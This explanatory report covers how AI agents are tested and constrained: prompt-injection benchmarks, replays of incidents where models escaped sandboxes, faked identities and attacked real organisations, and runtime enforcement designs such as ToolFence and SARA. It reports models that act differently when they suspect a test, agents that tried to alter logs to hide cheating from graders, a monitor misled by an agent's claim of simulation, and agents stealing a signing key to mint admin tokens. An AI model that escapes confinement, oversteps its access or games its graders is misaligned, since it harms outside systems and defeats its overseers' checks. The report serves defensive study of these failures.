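Most published tests of how agents use tools deal with prompt injection. In the usual design, which comes from the 2024 benchmark AgentDojo, testers give the agent an ordinary office task and hide an attacker's instructions in the data that its tools return. They check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it also did what the attacker wanted. Both checks matter because an agent that ignored everything it read would be safe from these attacks but useless.

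Recent models resist most of these attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for such attacks.

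OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive through emails, web pages, files or tool results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed against 3.32% and 2.94% of the indirect attacks. The indirect figure is the important one for an agent with credentials, since the support-ticket attack that Trend Micro described was indirect. These percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic cautions that they are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

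Developers also test whether an agent refuses users who ask it to do something malicious. Of the models Anthropic compared, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it adds to its products. The result is relevant to the risk of criminals using an agent, but it has little bearing on a case like PocketOS, where the user was honest and the agent overstepped on its own.

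A model can do very well on one of these tests and badly on another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. But the same model published its harmful package on PyPI when nobody had injected any instructions. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent harmful actions that originate with the model itself.

### Anthropic's repeat runs

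Anthropic built simulations of its past incidents and ran eight of its models through each one. An AI auditor set up the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

The first scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a doctored software package, deceived a person, or broke into someone else's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to be meaningful with this many runs.

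Another scenario gave the models tasks unrelated to hacking, in software engineering, data work and running servers, that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
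| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try. The models rank quite differently in the sandbox test and the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have some of the lowest rates of severely harmful behaviour in the hacking exercise, yet a version of each attacked a real organisation this year.

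Despite its score of 0%, Mythos 5.1 does not always stay inside its sandbox. During outside testing before its release, one of Anthropic's partners saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but it shows that a score of 0% on one set of tasks guarantees little about another.

In the last scenario, the models could get the flag only by following a simplified version of the route that OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also ran the scenario on a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This makes the result for the eight models more informative, because it shows that the test can detect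 the behaviour, at least in a model with a strong tendency towards it.

### The trouble with simulations

Anthropic warns against taking the rates literally. The auditor pushes the models towards misbehaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often customers' agents face an impossible task with unclear permissions.

A more awkward problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it believed that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after saying that the environment was a simulation.

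Mythos 5 gave the same justification while it was attacking a real company, so these results don't show that the newer models would attack only fake ones. Anthropic can't yet tell how much of the newer models' behaviour comes from correctly inferring that the scenario is staged, and how much comes from the biased reasoning behind the original incident. The staging can be clumsy, since a language model writes the supposed humans' messages and they can read that way.

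Replaying the transcripts of the real incidents avoids some of this, because they contain output from the real internet. Anthropic put several models into these transcripts just before the harmful step and let each take one turn. In Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 always declined to continue, and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead in the internal research model's transcript, at the point where that model began to attack neighbouring systems. The first result alone would have made Opus 5 look very safe.

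In these replays, the model takes a single turn after a long history of another model's decisions, so its answer doesn't show what it would have done if it had started the task itself.

### What the audits missed

Anthropic audits every model's behaviour before release. In September, it admitted that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It attributes this to never having tested a hacking exercise that gave some signs of being real and others of being simulated, and that could not be solved within the permitted systems.

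The incidents happened in hacking tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The records of those tests contained the worst behaviour, but nobody noticed it until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. A capture-the-flag exercise measures only whether the model gets the flag, so a model that fails and breaks into a stranger's database along the way gets the same score as one that gives up.

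Some warning signs were also too weak to act on. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released did slightly worse in behavioural tests than the version trained to accept failure. But the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs, so it didn't outweigh the staff's preference for the released version.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure occurs independently in each run with probability p, the chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

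Anthropic's first review found six runs with an intrusion among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of missing the failure. A developer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even at ten hours each, 70,000 runs would take about 80 years of agent time. A large company could run many of them in parallel, but a person or an automated system would still have to read the results.

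After release, customers carry out the big test without meaning to. A million sessions at the same rate would contain about 43 failures.

The runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the calculation illustrates scale and does not estimate how often released products attack anyone. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, almost 5,000 times the rate in those runs. At the higher rate, 13 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

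The assumption that runs are independent also fails for Anthropic's incidents. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, the one given to Opus 4.7, which was evidently much more dangerous than average. A tester might have seen the problem within a few dozen runs of that exercise, but could have completed 70,000 runs of other exercises without seeing it. Choosing the right situation helps more than adding runs, but before July nobody at Anthropic knew which situation that was.

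Opus 5 failed in none of the 129 browser scenarios, but by the same formula, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation treats each scenario as one independent trial and assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test.

### Attackers keep trying

Test results also depend on how many times the attacker tries. VentureBeat reports that a single injection attempt against Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

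If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt. They needed far more attempts than that, which is encouraging for defenders. But a buyer who looked only at the single-attempt figure would underestimate a patient attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than four.

OpenAI now tests with GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained through self-play. This is better than using a fixed list of attacks, which the model being tested can learn. But attackers can keep trying after testing ends. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

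### The access changes after the test

A pre-release test shows how an agent behaves with the tools, credentials and data it has during the test. Suppose the developers of the online shop run their repair agent several hundred times with a dummy deployment key, and it never touches the key. A month later, a colleague connects the customer database to the same laptop through an MCP server, and someone else replaces the deployment key with one that has broader permissions because the old one kept failing. The model is the one they tested, but the agent can now do much more damage, and neither change looks like a reason to repeat the test.

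The company that releases a model can't test how an agent will use its access, because it doesn't know what its customers will connect to the model. No test of Opus 4.6 included Railway's broad tokens.

OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its own systems. It writes that production environments change rapidly, and that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It thinks showing once that a protection works isn't enough. It wants organisations to test after release as well, by having AI agents continuously attack their production systems to check that the most important protections still hold.

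### The same model in a different setup

The best evidence that behaviour depends on configuration comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request) and harness of a released product. OpenAI found that the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 with the production setup.

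OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and describes the production setup as ChatGPT's in one part of its report and Codex's in another. It also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness, which would be useful to know because hundreds of agents had ignored the limit in the original prompt. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Perhaps a general instruction like this works better than a narrow rule about the exercise, or perhaps the harness accounted for most of the effect.

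Even if the exact factor is wrong, a test of the bare model can make a product look far more dangerous than it is. Testing the finished product can also make the model look safer than it will be in another company's agent, because a company that builds its own agent on an OpenAI model writes its own prompt and harness, and the hundredfold improvement may not carry over.

A good production setup makes failures rarer, which also makes the remaining ones harder to detect in testing. If a model attacked outside systems in 10% of runs with the research setup, testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the production setup cut that rate to a hundredth, they would need about 3,000 runs.

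Results for a single model also vary from one test to another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in OpenAI's test. In the UK institute's runs on the live internet, Sol did so in one run of 35, or about 3%. The two tests counted different things under different conditions, but a customer who asked how often Sol oversteps could have been given either figure.

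GPT-6 Astra, the next model, scored 0% in OpenAI's test. But according to Socket, which sells protection against malicious software packages, outside evaluators saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and create fake identities. OpenAI published those findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) but left them out of the launch announcement. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

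### Models that notice the test

Many models can detect when they are being tested. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of the model's behavioural audit using tools that read its internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong.

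cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of what this awareness does to the model's behaviour, either its direction or its size. One might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the results too optimistic. In Anthropic's repeat runs the effect seems to go the other way, since the models did severe harm only when they thought something was fake. A high score for awareness therefore means that the audit is less reliable, without indicating which way it errs.

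Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists limits of its own evidence, including that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Something like this had happened to Anthropic a few weeks earlier.

A model can also interfere with the scoring. OpenAI found that during ExploitGym its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the records its graders and monitors rely on, and the agents rarely tried to fool human reviewers. Still, a test would show little if the agent could edit the only record of it.

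### Testing or limits on access

The main argument for enforcing limits while an agent runs is that they work however rare the failure is. If the shop's agent can't contact the hosting company, it doesn't matter whether it would have tried to misuse the deployment key once in ten sessions or once in a million. The developers therefore don't need to run 70,000 tests to find the rate.

Limits on an agent's access share a weakness with tests, because someone has to anticipate the danger. Anthropic believed its tests were offline, so it had no reason to add a second barrier. Blocking everything except a short list of permitted actions requires less foresight, though someone still has to write the list.

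Official guidance doesn't settle whether enforcement should take priority over testing. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, has published a top ten for AI agents that includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges, but it doesn't rank the two approaches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has asked industry about least privilege for unpredictable agents. That question isn't a recommendation either, but it makes sense only if testing in advance can't reveal everything an agent will do.

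Testing can find faults before customers do, and some of these tests did. Outside evaluators caught Astra's fake identities in a simulation, where no maintainer had to deal with them. Before Mythos 5.1 was available to the public, Anthropic's partner found that the model could read files outside its sandbox.

Developers can also turn an incident into a permanent test. Anthropic has made its three scenarios a standard part of its checks before release, and is adding runs that last for thousands of turns, impossible tasks, and groups of agents working together. Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of November's system card, lists sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful packages to public registries. Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newest model was less inclined to escape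 in controlled tests. But if developers also train their models on situations like last summer's incidents, a better score may show only that the models have learned those situations.

Tests also help a company decide which rules to write, which would otherwise be guesswork. Before Anthropic's replays, it wasn't obvious that a notice forbidding access would restrain Opus 4.7, or that a working way to quit would stop the internal research model.

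Enforcement also needs testing, because a safeguard can fail for reasons that nobody would spot by reading its design. One of Anthropic's monitors uses an AI model to review records of agents' actions and written reasoning. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent had repeatedly written that everything was simulated and the monitor, like the agent, treated this as true. When the monitor saw only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

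## How does runtime enforcement decide what an agent may do?

Runtime enforcement makes every tool call pass through an enforcement point, which can refuse the call before it runs. A monitor that reads records, like the one Anthropic ran on the Mythos 5 incident, can only report what an agent has already done.

Suppose the online shop also uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has a tool for reading email and a payment tool that takes two arguments, a recipient and an amount. The owner asks it to pay Northgate Packaging the $100 the shop owes and says the invoice is in the inbox. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment of $100 to Northgate.

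### The path of one payment

1. The agent's software sends the proposed call to the enforcement point instead of running it.
2. The enforcement point establishes which agent is calling and which user it is working for. The agent's software proves its identity with a credential of its own, and the owner's identity comes from the session in which the owner logged in.
3. The enforcement point checks the call against a policy, then allows it, denies it or asks a person.
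4. If the policy allows the payment, the enforcement point obtains a credential that works for a few minutes and, ideally, only for this payment. It adds the credential after the model has finished writing the call, so the credential never enters the conversation.
5. The bank makes the payment. The enforcement point returns the result to the agent and records the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

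After a denial, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result and can carry on with whatever it is still allowed to do.

The interception at step 1 protects the shop only if the agent has no other route to the bank. If the agent can also run shell commands, and the bank's key is in a file on the same computer, it can pay people without using the payment tool. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it found a token and sent its own request to the hosting company. Jin and colleagues therefore designed Agentao, their software for running agents, so that local tools, plugins and outside services all go through a common permission layer, though Jin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety.

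Security engineers call step 4 just-in-time provisioning. An agent seems to need a credential before it can ask for one, so Surapani and colleagues separate identity from authority. The agent starts with a credential that proves only which agent is running, and it gets the authority to act after the system has checked the user, the policy and the proposed call. A thief who stole the identity credential could request payments, but the system would still check each request against the policy.

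Short-lived credentials make theft less useful, but if someone misleads the agent into making a call that the policy allows, the enforcement point will still supply a new, valid credential for it. The enforcement point also becomes a target because it can obtain credentials for everything the agent is allowed to use. OpenAI's agents showed the danger when they stole a signing key and made their own administrator tokens.

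The log has to connect each action with the person who asked for it. Surapani and colleagues also recommend making the log tamper-resistant, for example by storing in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that nobody can alter an old entry without causing a mismatch. They warn that a complete log contains private data and is a target for theft.

### The decision

The check at step 3 can be written as a function:

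decision = f(user, agent, task, tool, arguments, earlier actions)

The result is allow, deny or ask a person, and any of the six inputs can change it. For example, the bill-paying agent may use the payment tool to send Northgate $100 when the owner has given it the task "pay Northgate". Theenforcement wouldn't allow the payment if the request came from a summer intern, the coding agent tried to make it, the task were "summarise my inbox", the money were going to a stranger, or the agent had already made the same payment ten minutes earlier.

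A check that doesn't receive one of these inputs has to give the same result for any two calls that differ only in that input. Looking for missing inputs is therefore the easiest way to find out what a design will miss. Surapani and colleagues use a slightly longer list, which includes the time and the origin of the content that prompted the call.

Asking a person for approval helps only if they can tell what they are approving. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" recreates the confused deputy problem, with the user as the deputy. They want the approval request to show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and to offer choices such as approving once or editing the arguments. The shop's owner would learn much more from "Pay $100 to an account that appears only in this email" than from "Allow payment?". Surapani and colleagues would reserve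 such requests for consequential actions, including payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, because people who receive too many start approving them mechanically.

### A malicious invoice under two rules

Now suppose an attacker has altered the invoice to include a false notice that Northgate has changed banks, with the details of the attacker's own account. The agent relies on the notice and proposes a $100 payment to that account.

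A tool allowlist specifies which tools an agent may use. An agent that makes payments needs the payment tool on its list. If an attacker gets the agent to make a payment of an ordinary amount, the enforcement point allows the call and attaches a valid credential, and the bank has no reason to reject the payment.

An argument-level rule also checks the values in the call. Here it permits only one payment of $100 to Northgate. The attacker's account doesn't match, so the enforcement point denies the call without obtaining a credential, even if the text in the invoice hasn't been identified as an attack.

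Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this kind of attack within-tool hijacking and explain it with a very similar payment. Their system can take the permitted value from the user's request or from a trusted record that exists before the agent starts. The shop would need such a record because the owner gave a name and the bank needs an account number. The system also limits how often the agent may use a permission, so a second identical payment to Northgate would fail.

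The rule is weaker if the owner says only "pay the invoice in the inbox", because the recipient then has to come from the invoice. ToolFence can require that the account number came from that document, which stops a different email from replacing it. But if the invoice itself is forged, the attacker's account number satisfies the rule, and the same fraud catches human bookkeepers. The shop could address this by requiring the owner's confirmation at the enforcement point for any account that isn't already in its supplier records.

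### Cloud access rules and tool allowlists

The big cloud companies already check agents' calls. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, an agent runs under a role, a set of permissions that an administrator defines, and every call goes through Amazon's access system. The administrator can restrict the agent to particular groups of actions. Google's platform can attach a separate OAuth credential to each tool, and Microsoft's gives the agent a managed identity with a role.

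These systems receive the agent's identity and the requested action, but Surapani and colleagues find that they don't receive the task. Amazon's system can attribute every call to the agent's role, but the call doesn't identify who the agent is working for or what that person asked it to do. If the shop ran its agent this way, the access system couldn't distinguish a payment the owner had requested from one the agent attempted when asked only to summarize the inbox.

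They identify related gaps. The permissions name technical operations, such as calling a particular API, and can't express a limit like "only what this invoice requires". The systems also don't check what the agent read before it made the call. When one Bedrock agent passes part of a job to another, the permission to do so comes from the role and isn't narrowed to that part.

Surapani and colleagues worked from official documentation and did not audit any live systems, so individual companies may have filled some of these gaps themselves. Probably few have, though. In a 2026 survey the researchers cite, by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

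An extension to OAuth partly provides a format for the missing information by letting a request carry structured details of a single transaction. It is harder to turn "pay Northgate what we owe" into those details in a way that the bank can trust. A language model is the obvious tool for this, but the check is meant to avoid relying on the agent's own model.

Where the check runs also matters, because it determines what information the check can use. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains text asking the assistant to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the agent's main software has access to the user's request and a record of where the text came from, so it can deny both the salary lookup and the email. If the check instead runs in front of the email service, it has only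 a valid token and an outside recipient to go on, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through.

However, the check in the agent's software is easier to bypass, for instance if another agent sends the email by a different route. The check at the email service applies to every email, whichever agent sends it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a company needs both, because no single location both has the full context and controls every route.

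Allowlists are still useful, especially when the task doesn't need the dangerous tool at all. A calendar assistant without a payment tool can't be persuaded to make a payment, provided it has no other way to access the bank, and no one has to define a correct recipient. Allowlists help less with agents like the shop's, which need the dangerous tool every day.

### Written rules

Rule languages let an administrator set conditions on individual tool calls. Surapani and colleagues describe Progent, a research system whose rules cover both a tool's name and its arguments. It checks every call while the agent is running, and a rule can allow the call, deny it or provide an alternative. In AgentSpec, another research system, each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response.

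The shop could have a rule that allows payments of up to $500 to suppliers on an approved list and sends all other payments to the owner. This would stop the agent from paying the malicious invoice, because the attacker's account isn't on the list. Anyone can work out what the rule will do by reading it, and persuasive text in an email can't change the result.

But the rule doesn't depend on what the owner asked for today. If the invoice leads the agent to pay Northgate $499, or to pay a different approved supplier, the rule allows the payment. The shop could write a new rule for each payment, but then the owner might as well make the payments by hand.

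Rules about single calls also miss harmful combinations. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but it should not email the file. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to keep a record of earlier actions. Some research systems label private or untrusted information and track it from tool to tool, so that a rule can keep it out of certain calls. Tracking becomes difficult when a model summarises what it has read, because the same information then appears in different words.

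Surapani and colleagues found no system that limits what an agent may infer by combining sources it is allowed to read. An assistant with access to a user's calendar, location and contacts could infer a relationship that isn't recorded in any of them. A check on individual calls would allow each one, and a rule against forbidden sequences of calls would catch the inference only if somebody had anticipated it.

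### Permissions derived from the user's request

ToolFence is designed to write the rules automatically for each task. Before the agent reads any email or web page, a separate model call uses the user's request and a trusted description of the tools to produce a list of permissions for that task only. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, the number of times the agent may use it and the permitted source of each argument. A program that contains no language model then checks the agent's calls against the list.

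Li and colleagues define the check precisely. The program allows a call immediately only if at least one permission meets all of these conditions:

- The tool and its effect match the permission.
- The task has reached the stage at which the permission applies.
- Every argument satisfies its requirement.
- The permission has at least one use left.

Runtime enforcement can require a tool argument's value to match one from the request or a trusted record, require it to come from a specified part of another tool's output, or let the agent choose it freely. The agent should never freely choose the recipient of a payment, though it could choose the wording of a friendly note to a supplier.

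An invoice can't influence the permissions because the system writes them before anyone opens it. The invoice can supply a value that an existing permission calls for, but it can't add a new permission. Misleading tool descriptions from a malicious tool provider can't influence the permissions either, because the model that writes the permissions receives only descriptions that the system's operator has reviewed.

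The list can still be wrong. The model may misinterpret the request and write a permission that is too broad, which the checking program will then enforce. It may also leave out a step the task needs. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a file from a cloud drive, the agent may have to search the drive first to find the right file.

Besides allowing or denying a call, ToolFence can send it for review. When no permission covers the call, an isolated model reviews the agent's proposal with its exact arguments. If the reviewer approves, the system adds a permission and the agent has to propose the call again. Review makes the system more flexible but weakens the protection, because the agent may already have read the attacker's text, and that text may have prompted the proposal.

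*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, a system that also treats the user's request as the source of all authority but doesn't fix the permissions beforehand. The agent reads outside material normally, while a separate model looks for passages that suggest an action and records the suggested actions and values. When the agent later proposes a call with real effects, SARA checks whether the user's goal, the earlier authorised steps and its arguments support the call independently of those passages.

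Suppose a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. SARA can accept the file's name from a search result because the name helps carry out the request. If the same result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, the user's request doesn't justify following it. The address gains no authority by appearing again in later results. Otherwise, an attacker's suggestion could come to look like an established fact over a long task.

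SARA suits tasks whose steps nobody can predict, but it makes more judgments after the agent has read untrusted text, and the paper acknowledges that these can be wrong. ToolFence makes fewer such judgments and depends more on getting the initial list right. Neither helps much with a request like "sort out the invoices", which doesn't specify the recipients or amounts.

### A second check when the action takes effect

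An approval can lapse between the policy check and the action. Suppose the owner approves the payment to Northgate, then learns that the boxes never arrived and withdraws the approval. The agent has already prepared the payment but hasn't sent it. When it later sends the payment, a check of the arguments still passes because the recipient and amount haven't changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change that should have cancelled it, such as someone rewriting the script the user had approved. LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents, also run approved calls without checking the approval again.

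An agent can't be relied on to notice when an approval has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose instructions included the authorisation rule. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five usually went ahead without authority, even when they had a tool that would have shown it.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking again at the last moment when the service could still stop the action. The service needs a single justification that contains an approval still valid for this exact action, facts that are still true, earlier steps that have finished, and a way of carrying out the action that nobody has cancelled.

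This last condition is needed because separate checks can pass on different approvals. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, they approve the change again, then withdraw the second approval. A service that checks separately for a valid approval and for evidence about the current version will find both, because the first approval is still valid and the withdrawn one mentions version 8. But no valid approval covers a change to version 8. The service must find a single justification that meets every condition, rather than a different justification for each.

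Enforcement is harder when one system records approvals and another makes the payments. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that names the exact action and expires. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the payment, so nothing can change in between. The reservation resembles the short-lived credential at step 4, but the check happens at the moment of payment.

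The service that carries out the action has to support this check. A small shop can't add it to its bank's software, although it could add one to its own stock database. The policy also has to list every fact that matters. If it doesn't include whether the boxes arrived, missing boxes won't stop the payment unless the owner withdraws the approval. If the owner approves a payment to the attacker, the second check confirms only that the approval is still valid.

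### Review by another model

A company can also use another language model to judge whether a tool call is acceptable. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called "auto-review" has a second model review any tool call that requires elevated permissions before it runs. Codex then either blocks the call or asks the user.

A reviewing model can in principle use all six inputs to the decision, including a task written in ordinary language, so nobody has to write a rule for each supplier. The model might treat $100 for boxes as normal but flag that Northgate's account has changed since last month.

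It might also believe the invoice's explanation that Northgate has changed banks. If the reviewer reads the same text as the agent, the attacker could persuade both. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* cites research in which injected text manipulated models meant to detect attacks. Anthropic's monitor made a related mistake when it accepted the Mythos 5 agent's claim that everything was simulated.

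Withholding the invoice from the reviewer would remove that risk, but then the reviewer couldn't check that the amount matches the bill. It would have only the owner's request to pay Northgate and the account the agent proposed. A rule with access to the supplier's record can compare those two just as well, and it gives the same answer every time.

Classifiers are narrower than general reviewers because they detect particular kinds of input or action. A classifier trained to detect hacking has no basis for blocking a $100 payment to the wrong account, because the call looks like any other payment.

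Surapani and colleagues would let a risk score decide when an otherwise permitted call needs extra approval, but never override a fixed prohibition. If the shop bans payments to new accounts without the owner's consent, a low risk score shouldn't lift the ban. They take the same view of safety training, which makes a model propose fewer unauthorised actions but can't guarantee that it will propose none. ToolFence similarly applies fixed rules to expected calls and a model to unexpected ones.

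### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July 2026

The two companies have tightened the environments in which they train and test models. Their most basic change is to network access. OpenAI now bars high-risk test and training work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. The ban on indirect routes is the important part because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a package service. High-risk work can use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and other research can fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

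OpenAI runs untrusted code from models inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the real one. It restricts their connections both at the sandbox and in the wider computer cluster, so that a single failure shouldn't let the code escape. These limits deny every call to a forbidden destination, regardless of the task, the arguments or the agent's reason for making the call.

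In October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. These findings show that building a closed network takes ongoing work.

In April, Anthropic began a security drive that included blocking outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Since July, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a hardened sandbox without internet access by default. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the organisation should verify this before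 every evaluation.

The API keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, much as Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub credential off the agent's machine. This protects only the keys kept outside it, so it wouldn't stop an agent from using a working token it found in a public dataset.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that checks an agent's behaviour in real time during tests. It looks for aggressive probing of the environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access, which was the problem in Anthropic's own incidents. If it detects one of these, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in reinforcement learning, adjusted so that training doesn't reward the model for evading it.

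OpenAI relies more on detecting trouble and stopping the work. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, including probes of a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer and an agent that investigates. People respond to the findings. By November, the monitoring covered all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

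OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, says that training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that when staff order a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

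In July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the tests. A faster switch wouldn't have helped much if they spent most of that time deciding whether to use it. Another new rule may matter more, because staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But even 35 seconds is too slow to stop some actions, such as the PocketOS agent's deletion of the company's data, which took nine seconds.

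Most of these changes confine models that the companies are still developing or testing. Anthropic's rules for outside testers don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards. A customer whose agent pays suppliers still has to decide which accounts may receive money, and put that rule where the agent can't bypass it.

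## How well does runtime enforcement work, and what does it cost?

In published tests, checking each tool call before it runs stops nearly all simple prompt injections and more than half of the most elaborate ones. The checks also keep agents from finishing some harmless work, and how much they block depends heavily on how the rules are written.

### Attacks on test agents

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence, which derives a list of permissions from the user's request, on four collections of attacks. They used 609 pairings from AgentDojo, each combining an office task with an attacker's goal. In 85 of them, the attacker needs only a tool that the task already uses, as with the shop's altered invoice. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions, and ASB hides them in tool results and the agent's stored memory. AgentLAB spreads them over many records that an agent comes across during a long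 task.

The agents ran on four models. These are the results for one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| Collection | Attacks that succeeded without ToolFence | With ToolFence | Tasks completed with no attack, without ToolFence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

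No AgentDojo attack got past ToolFence on any of the four models. When attacked, agents usually completed more of their users' tasks with ToolFence than without it, because the attack no longer diverted them.

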